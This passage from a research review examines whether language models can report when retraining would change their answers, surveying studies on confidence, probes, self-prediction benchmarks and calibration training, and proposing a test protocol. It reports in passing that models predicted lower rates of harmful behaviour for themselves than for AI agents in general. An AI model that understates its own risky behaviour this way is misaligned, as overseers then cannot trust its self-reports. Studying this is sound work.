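This is the most direct evidence that one model can be used to predict how its retrained versions would answer, because the researchers trained those versions. Local stability was a clearly better predictor than confidence on four datasets, about equal on Diabetes and slightly worse on German Credit. In a separate test on Adult, training one model and measuring its local stability took 24 minutes, compared with about nine hours for training and running 100 models.

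The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experiments. It assumes that the fine-tuned models average out to a target model, stay close to it near the input and vary smoothly. For a margin ε above a threshold that depends on how much the models differ, it states

P(target model's probability ≥ local stability − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

With 30 copies and a generous margin of 0.5, the right-hand side is only about 21%. Raising it to 95% would take nearly 400 copies. The guarantee also can't justify a warning, because low local stability doesn't prove that the prediction will change. It only lets high local stability support a claim that the prediction will hold.

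On a hospital dataset of about 100,000 patient records, 20% of test predictions had high confidence but low local stability. The researchers did not retrain 40 models on this dataset because it would have taken more than five days, so nobody knows how many of those predictions retraining would have changed.

All the versions in these experiments shared their pretraining and chose from a fixed list of classes. An AI assistant writes free text, where an altered embedding can change the wording without changing the claim. A developer would need a way to compare meanings before using the measure on an assistant.

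### What probes can read

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information that its output probabilities don't show. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts such information from a weighted sum of activations. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to predict when the 65-billion-parameter version would be confident about the next token.

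The researchers compared only tokens on which the smaller model was about equally uncertain, so its entropy gave little help. On Wikipedia articles, the best entropy cut-off had an AUROC of 0.54, while the probe reached 0.93. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on code. These tests left out borderline cases. When the researchers included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

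They also tried a method without probes. They showed the model one of its own guesses as a hint and checked how readily it repeated the guess, expecting it to rely on the hint more when it lacked knowledge. This method's AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but near chance for the Pythia models.

One model's activations can help predict another model's behaviour. Ahdritz and colleagues used a small model's activations to predict whether a larger model would be confident, but they did not predict whether retrained versions of the small model would give different answers. If every larger model has learned a fact that the small one hasn't, the small model's retrained versions may all make the same wrong guess. Training a probe to predict retraining instability would require labels from retrained versions.

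### When several answers are correct

Most tests of uncertainty use questions with a single correct answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show that common methods fail when a question has several. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to "Name one essential component of the fire triangle." A model that divides its probability among the three has high entropy, even though it may understand the subject perfectly.

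The researchers built two sets of such questions and estimated how likely each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions the underlying fact. They then tested whether each method assigned higher uncertainty to questions where the model's probabilities were further from these estimates. Their score is interpreted the same way as AUROC.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA, the smaller of the two new sets. Scores for probes fell from 0.65–0.80 to 0.56–0.65, and the score for disagreement among three different language models fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5. Results on the other set, AmbigQA, were slightly better but still poor. The reference probabilities are approximate, since Wikipedia's counts may not match what an ideal model would learn.

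Tomov and colleagues also prove that any set of output probabilities is compatible with both perfect knowledge and a large error, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can always distinguish the two. Ensembles have the same problem. If three models each assign probability 1 to a different component, they disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction exactly matches an even three-way split.

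These experiments measure how far answers are from the truth, not whether retraining changes them. The three certain models do give different answers, and a developer counting changed answers would be right to record that. But heat, fuel and oxygen don't conflict as answers to this question, so the flip rate should be zero. A warning based on entropy or raw disagreement would appear on many such harmless questions. The assistant could avoid the problem by listing all three components.

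### Where a warning could work

Disclosure based on one model is best supported for fine-tuned classifiers with fixed categories, such as a model that assesses loan applications. Local stability closely tracked actual disagreement among retrained versions on five of six datasets, and a developer could check whether this holds for a new task by fine-tuning a few dozen models once.

For factual questions with one correct answer, low confidence is a reasonable starting point for deciding when to warn users, because it predicted lost answers fairly well on multiple-choice tests. It would miss cases where each version is sure of a different answer. For code and long mathematical answers, confidence before an update is too unreliable to support warnings on individual responses. None of these studies tested moral or political verdicts.

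How useful a warning is also depends on how often retraining changes answers. Suppose a signal catches 70% of the answers that retraining would change and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, roughly what an AUROC of 0.83 allows. If retraining changes 300 of 1,000 answers, the signal produces 350 warnings, of which 210 are right. If retraining changes only 50, it produces 225 warnings, of which 35 are right. The same signal could therefore justify saying "retraining would probably change this" for obscure facts, but at most "retraining might change this" for ordinary questions.

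Developers can read probabilities, embeddings and activations, but most users see only the text of the answer. A warning reaches these users only if the developer's software adds it or the model states it.

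## What models report about themselves when asked

A model's warning that retraining might change its answer is useful only if the model can report something true about itself. Researchers have tested this ability by asking models how sure they are, why they are unsure, and whether a different prompt would change their answer. These questions are all about a single trained model, so a model that answered them perfectly might still be unable to predict what a retrained version would do.

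### How sure are you?

The main techniques for getting models to report their confidence date from 2022 and 2023, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to mathematics questions, and Kadavath and colleagues had models rate the probability that a proposed answer was true. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They found the stated probabilities better calibrated than those estimated by sampling. In 2024, however, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence.

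*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of confidence on 80 models available by mid-2025, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law. All three measures came from a single response: the confidence the model stated as a number, the average probability of its tokens, and the strength of hedges such as "probably", as rated by another model.

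Hedges did best on both calibration and AUROC, beating the next-best measure by roughly 10%. Part of that lead may be an artefact, because the rating model tended to rate responses that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so small models appeared to recognise their errors when they had only failed to follow the format. The researchers also checked the rating model only on a small scale.

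More accurate models did not necessarily give better uncertainty estimates. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered 67% of the questions correctly, about 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1, but its uncertainty estimates were among the best on all three measures. The average AUROC was over 10% higher for mathematics, physics, biology and health than for law, history, philosophy and psychology. This is a problem for retraining disclosure, because retraining probably changes answers most often on obscure facts.

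Kim and Kang offer a reason why earlier comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities disagreed. They tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probabilities after different preceding text. In one condition that text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

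Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities for the same answers scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. A model's stated confidence therefore appears more informative than its token probabilities when the bare question is used, but less informative when the original prompt is used. The better measure switched in 13 of the 20 combinations, although only 8 switches were statistically clear. Most of the change came from the instruction, since a prompt that asked only for a short guess already made the two measures about equal.

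The average token score also rose with context, from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. The scores understated the models' accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and overstated it in all 20 after the original prompt. Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average than the token scores in either condition. It typically differed from accuracy by 43 percentage points, compared with about 31 for the token scores.

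Stated confidence also depended on things other than correctness. When the researchers supplied answers for the models to rate, the models stated nearly the same confidence in correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Their ratings changed with how a correct answer was written and were biased toward their own wrong answers. If a model stated a 30% chance that retraining would change its answer, that estimate could be just as sensitive to wording.

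### Do the hedges match the model's own consistency?

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models for faithful uncertainty on ten sets of questions. Each claim in a response was checked against twenty further responses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how decisively the original response worded it. These ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, so the measure is fairly noisy.

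When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, at best barely above the 0.5 expected from wording unrelated to confidence. Many responses stated answers without hedging even when the further responses contradicted them. With the best simple prompt for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

A more elaborate system prompt, which described the model as highly sensitive to its own mental states and gave examples of hedging language, helped more. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Prompts that kept the hedging examples but left out the description produced between half and four fifths of the gain across the four models tested this way. Much of the problem was therefore that the models could hedge with some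 accuracy but didn't unless encouraged to.

Liu and colleagues tested a published method that is meant to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy by having it list facts and reflect on them first, but the method lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. A developer who trained a model to disclose accurately whether retraining would change its answers would also have to check that its other statements of uncertainty had not become worse.

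All twenty further responses came from the same weights as the first, so these scores do not measure retraining instability.

### Is the problem in the question or in you?

An unsure assistant could ask the user to clarify the question or look the answer up. To choose well, it has to know whether the question is incomplete or its own ability is too limited. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “I Don’t Know”*, built UA-Bench to test this with 3,505 questions, of which 1,839 have a definite answer and 1,666 do not. They tested 18 models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without extended thinking.

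The model had to answer each question, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question had an answer that the model could not reliably find. The researchers counted "Model Uncertain" as the right reply for a model whenever it failed to answer an answerable question correctly, rather than deciding in advance which questions were too hard.

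Each label has an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases that the model labelled correctly with how often the label was correct when the model used it. A perfect score is 100. The table shows selected results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: flawed question (F1) | Knowledge: own limits (F1) | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: flawed question (F1) | Mathematics: own limits (F1) |
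|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

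Accuracy on the knowledge questions is low because most of them normally require a web search or a database, and the models had neither. Every model was better here at recognising flawed questions than its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most knowledge questions correctly but was among the weaker models at acknowledging its limits. The thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model failed on about 135 of the 674 answerable mathematics problems and attributed none of these failures to its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning can lead a model to treat every problem as one it can solve, so that it attributes its failures to the question.

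Two opposite mistakes were typical. One problem gives the ratio between two people's rates of making chocolate and asks how much they made together, but never gives either rate. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then reported that they were unable to work them out, although no solver could have. Another question asks about a joke that somebody removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

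These mistakes were mostly about the reason for abstaining, and the decision to abstain was more stable. On one set of 165 questions, GPT-5 mini abstained 92% of the time when it could reply "I don't know" and 91% when it had to give one of the two reasons.

The researchers improved the labels by rewriting mathematics problems to be either incomplete or extremely difficult, then using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct labels. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, the F1 score for recognising its own limits rose from 18.7 to 60.8 in mathematics and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, which the training had not covered, and accuracy did not fall. When they trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on answerable problems, it became much worse at spotting flawed ones, and its F1 score in mathematics fell from 68.6 to 21.4. Ordinary training for correct answers can therefore damage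 a model's ability to describe its own uncertainty.

The "Model Uncertain" label does not show whether retraining would change the answer. Every retrained version might also not know the deleted joke and admit it, so their replies would agree. Retrained versions could also disagree about a question that the current model answers correctly, where UA-Bench counts any admission of uncertainty as a mistake. The "Data Uncertain" label could help in a different way, by identifying questions that retrained versions might interpret differently.

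### Would a different prompt change your answer?

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and checked whether the predictions were right. They define self-modelling as the ability to answer questions about one's own behaviour correctly, by any means. A model can succeed by examining its internal state, using clues in the prompt or knowing how language models generally behave.

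Their simplest example is a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset was 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

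In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether its answer would differ. Both models said no, explaining that the note conflicted with the stated relationship and that they would rely on the relationship. They had done the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer and reason, but its reply counted as correct because it had switched to 622 in only three of ten attempts. All three models seem to have described what a careful solver would do, which happened to be accurate only for Claude Opus 4.7.

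Opus 4.7 made a similar error when the researchers asked how likely its code for a programming task was to call certain built-in functions. It predicted 92% because it considered one of them, max(), the usual choice. It used such a function in one of five attempts.

The full benchmark has nine tasks based on mathematics, programming, harmful requests and questions that test for social bias. The researchers scored yes-or-no and multiple-choice predictions as right or wrong. For predictions of a probability, they used

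score = 1 − (predicted probability − measured frequency)²

For the programming example, this gives 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48, which is a generous score for such a poor prediction. Raw scores can mislead in other ways too. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" scores 0.95 without knowing anything about particular edits. The main measure is therefore the skill score, the improvement over a simple predictor that knows only the model's average behaviour:

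skill = model's score − simple predictor's score

A score of zero means the model did as well as the simple predictor, and a negative score means it did worse. The simple predictor has an advantage because it uses the model's actual average, which the model has to guess. A model might therefore score below zero even if it could tell which edits were riskier, because it misjudged how often edits changed its answers.

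Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. They compare this with a ceiling of 1, but their definitions make that ceiling unreachable. On a yes-or-no task, always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time, which leaves at most 0.5 to gain. For predicted probabilities, the maximum gain is 0.25. A perfect model could average at most about 0.54 across the nine tasks, so 0.147 is still low, but less so than a ceiling of 1 suggests.

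Most of the skill comes from two tasks, in which the model predicts its own output or writes an edit that would change its answer. The simple predictor's score on these two is set at zero, so any success counts as skill. The table shows skill on all nine tasks for three open models before and after training on a mixture of tasks.

| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
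| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | −0.06 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
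| What confidence did you state earlier? | −0.26 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.06 | −0.22 → −0.03 |
| How likely is a given feature in your output? | −0.12 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 | −0.10 → −0.04 |
| What will you output? | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Average | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

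Without the last two tasks, average skill after training is almost exactly zero for all three models. On the two tasks closest to retraining disclosure, which ask whether an edit will change the answer and how likely that is, no model beat the simple predictor after training. The models did somewhat better at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change the answer, which fits the idea that they can identify a risky edit more easily than estimate how often edits succeed.

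### What the training taught

The researchers collected questions from about 100 public datasets and had another model propose edits. They ran the target model on the original and edited versions of each prompt and recorded whether its answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the target model to predict the recorded result, with a bonus for using the right format.

Some of the improvement came only from formatting, because the benchmark gives the worst possible score to any reply a program can't read. Zeng and colleagues estimate that more accurate self-reports accounted for 88% of the gain in raw scores for Qwen3-8B, which gained the least overall, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS.

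Training on a single task did not teach the models to predict changed answers either. After training only on the yes-or-no question about edits, their skill on that question was −0.02 for Llama, −0.09 for Qwen3 and 0.01 for GPT-OSS. The researchers also trained Llama only to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer, then tested it on all nine tasks. Fine-tuning on example replies lowered its average skill from −0.01 to −0.07, while the best reinforcement learning run raised it to 0.07. The fine-tuned model often produced gibberish on tasks it had not been trained on.

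This training came close to the question of retraining because, for most tasks, the target model learned to predict an earlier version of itself. The researchers recorded its behaviour before training started and didn't update those records as its weights changed. They used this shortcut because they expected the two versions to behave almost identically, and they tested each finished model against its own current behaviour. The results don't show whether the model could have reported where the two versions differed.

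### Introspection or general knowledge?

A model may predict its own behaviour well without having any special insight into itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) argues that language models can learn about themselves through introspection. It tests this by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. If the first model does better, it may have information about itself that the other model lacks.

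Zeng and colleagues made similar comparisons and got mixed results. They trained Llama and Qwen models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, then had each predict the behaviour of both. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. This weakens the case for introspection on these tasks but does not refute it, because Llama was much worse at the tasks before training. A weak model with some access to its own workings could still predict its behaviour less accurately than a stronger model without that access.

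In another pairing, each model did better on itself. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.129 at predicting its own behaviour, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on itself, compared with 0.085 for Qwen3-8B. The paper labels these as scores for estimating the effect of edits, but the two self-prediction scores equal the models' published averages over all nine tasks, so the label is probably wrong. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the predicting model's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself.

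This dispute matters less for retraining disclosure than it might seem, because even complete access to its own weights would not tell a model what different weights would produce. General knowledge might help more. A model that knows that language models often give conflicting dates for obscure events could usefully warn users about such a date without any introspection. Another model could give the same warning, which would be just as useful to the user if it appeared on the right answers.

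### How far these questions are from retraining

Suppose half the versions of a model give 1893 as the year a play opened and the other half give 1897, all with high confidence. The user has a version that answers 1893. The table shows the ideal reply to each kind of question.

| Question to the model | What researchers check it against | Ideal reply from this version |
|---|---|---|
| How sure are you? | The correct answer, over many questions | At most 50%, on average over such answers |
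| How firmly do you hold this answer? | Further responses from the same model | Very firmly |
| Is the problem in the question or in you? | Whether the question has an answer and the model found it | "In me" if 1893 is wrong; otherwise just the date |
| Would this edit change your answer? | The same model's response to the edited prompt | No, if the model keeps to 1893 |
| Would a retrained version disagree? | Answers from retrained versions | Yes, about half would |

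Only the first reply would alert the user regardless of whether 1893 was correct, and it would not explain why. The second and fourth replies could be accurate and still leave the user more confident in a date that half the versions reject.

None of these studies asked a model whether a retrained version would disagree and then checked the reply against retrained models. The question about edits is the most similar, because it also concerns the effect of a specific change. Its poor results are a reason for caution, but they do not settle whether models could predict the effects of retraining. A model might misjudge how it reacts to a misleading note and still recognise that an obscure date is the kind of answer that varies between training runs.

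Testing whether retraining changes an answer takes more work than testing whether an edit does. A researcher can test an edit by running the same model again, but testing retraining requires training other versions of the model first. The researcher can then use those versions to check thousands of replies.

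## How to elicit a retraining disclosure and test it

Researchers have already built most of the parts of a test for retraining disclosure. The following test is a proposal that combines them:

1. Name the set of plausible retrainings. In a first test, the developer might repeat the whole of training and change only the seed.
2. Train several new versions, for example five, and drop any that the developer would not have released.
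3. Put the same 1,000 questions to the deployed model and to every new version, 21 times each, and keep each version's most frequent answer.
4. Decide which of the new versions' answers conflict with the deployed model's, and calculate the flip rate for each question.
5. In a fresh conversation, show the deployed model the question and its own answer, and ask how likely a retrained version is to contradict it.
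6. Score these reports against the flips.

### Making the versions and counting the flips

The new versions have to come from real training runs. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that noisy copies of one model may stay so close to it that they hardly disagree with it, even when it is wrong. Copies that share most of their training also understate disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when two runs branched apart later in training, their final weights were more strongly correlated. A developer could use a strong correlation as a quick warning that the flip rate will be too low.

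Repeated answers remove sampling noise only when a version has a clear preference. Suppose two versions both assign 60% to yes and 40% to no. With 21 answers each, their majorities will differ 29% of the time, even though retraining changed nothing. If both assign 90% to yes, this almost never happens. The developer can measure this noise by collecting a second batch of answers from the deployed model and comparing it with the first as if it came from another version, since any flips between the two batches must be noise.

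Setting the temperature to zero may not produce a version's most common answer, because choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to a different one. Server load can also still change the output. Thinking Machines explains how to prevent this by rewriting three operations, which slows the model somewhat.

Another option is to keep all the answers instead of choosing the most frequent one. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups answers by meaning, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement, and then splits their entropy into variation within models and disagreement between them.

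For 1,000 questions, the developer would probably use another language model to judge whether each pair of answers conflicts, and have people check a sample. Small judging errors matter when flips are rare. If the true flip rate is 3% and the judge catches every conflict but also wrongly flags 2% of compatible pairs, about two fifths of the recorded flips will be false.

### Separating retraining from resampling and error

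The prompt has to specify which kind of change the developer means, because otherwise a model may answer based on its general confidence. The table gives one possible wording for each question.

| Subject | Sample prompt | What the developer checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | "Suppose your developer trained you again from scratch with the same data and method but a different random seed. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the new version's usual answer would contradict the answer above?" | Answers from retrained versions |
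| Resampling | "Suppose you, with no change to your weights, answered this question again in a new conversation. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the new answer would contradict the answer above?" | Further answers from the deployed model |
| Error | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the answer above is wrong?" | The correct answer |

The developer should ask these questions in separate conversations so that one number does not influence the next. If the chosen set of plausible retrainings includes new data, the first prompt has to mention the new data too.

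Two kinds of question can test whether a model distinguishes the three prompts. For a false story that every version has learned, the probability of error should be high, and the resampling and retraining probabilities should be low. When each version consistently gives its own date for an obscure event, the retraining probability should be high and the resampling probability low. A model that gives similar numbers for all three prompts in both cases is probably expressing general doubt regardless of the prompt.

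### Scoring the reports

A suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = mean of (reported probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a retrained version contradicts the deployed model on 20 of 100 questions. The table compares a model that always reports 0.20 with one that reports 0.60 on 25 questions and 0.05 on the other 75.

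| Report | Questions | Flips | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 20 × 0.80² + 80 × 0.20² = 16.0 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 15 | 15 × 0.40² + 10 × 0.60² = 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 5 | 5 × 0.95² + 70 × 0.05² = 4.7 |

The constant report has a Brier score of 0.160. The varied reports score (6.0 + 4.7) / 100, or about 0.107, which is a third lower. Because the constant report uses only the average flip rate, this proportional reduction is the Brier skill score, 1 − 0.107 / 0.160, or about 0.33. Zeng and colleagues instead define their skill score as the difference between the two Brier scores, which here would be 0.053. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

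Even a model that reported every flip rate exactly would not score zero. If a question has a flip rate of 0.6, the best possible report is 0.60, which still scores 0.24 on average. The score therefore means little until the developer compares it with a baseline on the same questions.

Five retrained versions are too few to check a report on a single question. If the true flip rate is 0.2, the standard error of the measured rate is

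√(0.2 × 0.8 / 5) ≈ 0.18

About a third of the time, none of the five versions would flip. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 64 versions. Averaging over 1,000 questions removes much of this noise, but not all of it, because the same five versions answer every question and one unusual version can shift the whole result. The developer can check for this by recalculating the score with each version left out in turn.

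In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They accounted for similar noise by estimating a ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. In the example above, suppose the true flip rates are 0.60 for the 25 questions and 0.067 for the other 75. A model that reported these rates exactly would reach a correlation of about 0.58 with the flips of one retrained version, and 0.85 with flip rates measured on five. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be a strong result when testing against one retrained version but a mediocre one when testing against five.

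### Controls

A model can easily get a good score from general knowledge, without knowing anything particular about itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed this by testing twelve models on nine sets of behaviours, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how its own rate would vary between situations. The table shows, for several kinds of prediction, the average correlation with the model's measured behaviour.

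| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

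Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it introduced a bias. When Blandfort and Pawar gave only a description and asked about harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model might likewise understate how often retraining changes its own answers, so the developer should also ask how often retraining changes the answers of AI assistants in general.

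Other studies find signs of self-knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'. The results may conflict partly because the studies asked about different things. A model explaining one answer can draw on the computation that produced it, but no single computation contains a rate across many situations. Retraining instability looks more like a rate, and it is harder still to report because it also depends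 on other models.

A retraining test should also have a second model predict which of the deployed model's answers would change after retraining. One of the retrained versions would be an especially demanding comparison, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models explained other models better the more similar the two were. If an unrelated small model predicts the changes as well as the deployed model does, the developer can use the small model to produce the warnings and leave the deployed model alone.

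Ordinary confidence is the most important baseline for judging whether the retraining prompt is worth using. The developer first has to convert confidence into a flip probability, which they can do by measuring how often answers flip at each confidence level on one set of questions. They can then use those rates to predict flips on another set. If the answers to the retraining prompt predict flips no better than these rates do, the prompt adds nothing beyond ordinary confidence.

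The second set should cover different topics from the first. If questions about one town's buildings appear in both sets, a model can do well by learning that this town is obscure. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on a development set, fixed them, and ran the final test once. A developer who trains the model on measured flips should also hold back some retrained versions for testing, because the model could learn to predict the quirks of one unusual version.

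### Fitting reports to sampled entropy

A model that fails the test might still learn to pass it. No published method seems to train models to report when retraining would change their answers, but several recent ones train them to report other kinds of uncertainty, and a developer could adapt those methods.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to report how likely its answer was to be wrong. They first sampled several answers to each question and calculated an entropy score from how much their meanings varied. Using questions with known answers, they then converted this score s into a probability of error:

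probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A·s + B)))

The constants A and B came from fitting the curve to the model's actual mistakes. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for stating a number close to this probability.

Jenane and colleagues used 18,000 training questions and a single processor for 10 to 14 hours. Calibration error, the average gap between stated uncertainty and the actual error rate, fell from 42% to 7.2% on trivia and search questions, and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. The training also carried over to school mathematics, where calibration error fell from 32% to about 3%, although AUROC reached only 0.67.

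The developer could adapt this method to retraining with little extra work by keeping the entropy score but fitting A and B to measured flips instead of mistakes. However, every question with the same entropy would then get the same predicted flip rate, so the model would miss cases where each version is confident but gives a different date. To cover those cases, the developer would have to replace entropy with the flip rate measured on each training question.

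The reward would also have to change. Jenane and colleagues reward a small absolute gap between the report and the target, which works when the target is a smooth probability. If the target is whether one retrained version flipped, the model would learn to report 0 whenever a flip is less likely than not. For a flip rate of 0.2, reporting 0 gives an average absolute gap of 0.20, while the honest report of 0.20 gives 0.32. Using a squared gap, as in the Brier score, avoids this problem.

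### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The target for each score was how consistently the same model made that sentence's claim in repeated responses, which measured faithful uncertainty.

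Their method adds a second prediction. The model also estimates what share of its confidence scores are close to their targets, and the researchers calculate how good this estimate was:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When a response's confidence scores are more faithful than average for that question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. This favours responses in which the model reported its consistency accurately and also correctly judged how accurate that report was.

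The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's average faithfulness score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the same reinforcement learning without the second prediction. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 without the second prediction. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. The second prediction had a mixed effect on factual calibration. It worsened Llama's Brier score against correctness from 0.20 to 0.26, making the model's confidence a less accurate guide to whether its answers were correct, but improved Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.19.

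The adapted method would compare each sentence with responses from retrained versions instead of repeated responses from the same model. The model's second prediction would then be about how accurate its flip predictions are. That could be useful because a model might predict flips well for historical dates and badly for legal questions, and learn to recognise the difference. The good results on repeated responses may not carry over to retrained versions.

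### Explicit signals in the response

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared two places for a model to signal uncertainty. One model stated a confidence score after its answer, while another emitted a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact.

The reward for a confidence score p was 2p − p² if the answer was correct and −p² if it was wrong. This is the negative of the Brier score, plus one point for a correct answer. Across five sets of factual questions, training reduced calibration error from 0.357 to 0.036. Before training, the model gave more than 50% confidence to 88.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.2% afterwards. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected one rose from 24.5% to 27.4%.

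A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a complete answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

Both signals were also useful for deciding when to search for evidence. When the confidence score triggered searches, the model searched on 48% of questions and gave exactly matching answers to 41.6% of all questions, compared with 28.4% for a model that always searched. A retraining warning could likewise prompt the assistant to look up an unstable date before the user sees it.

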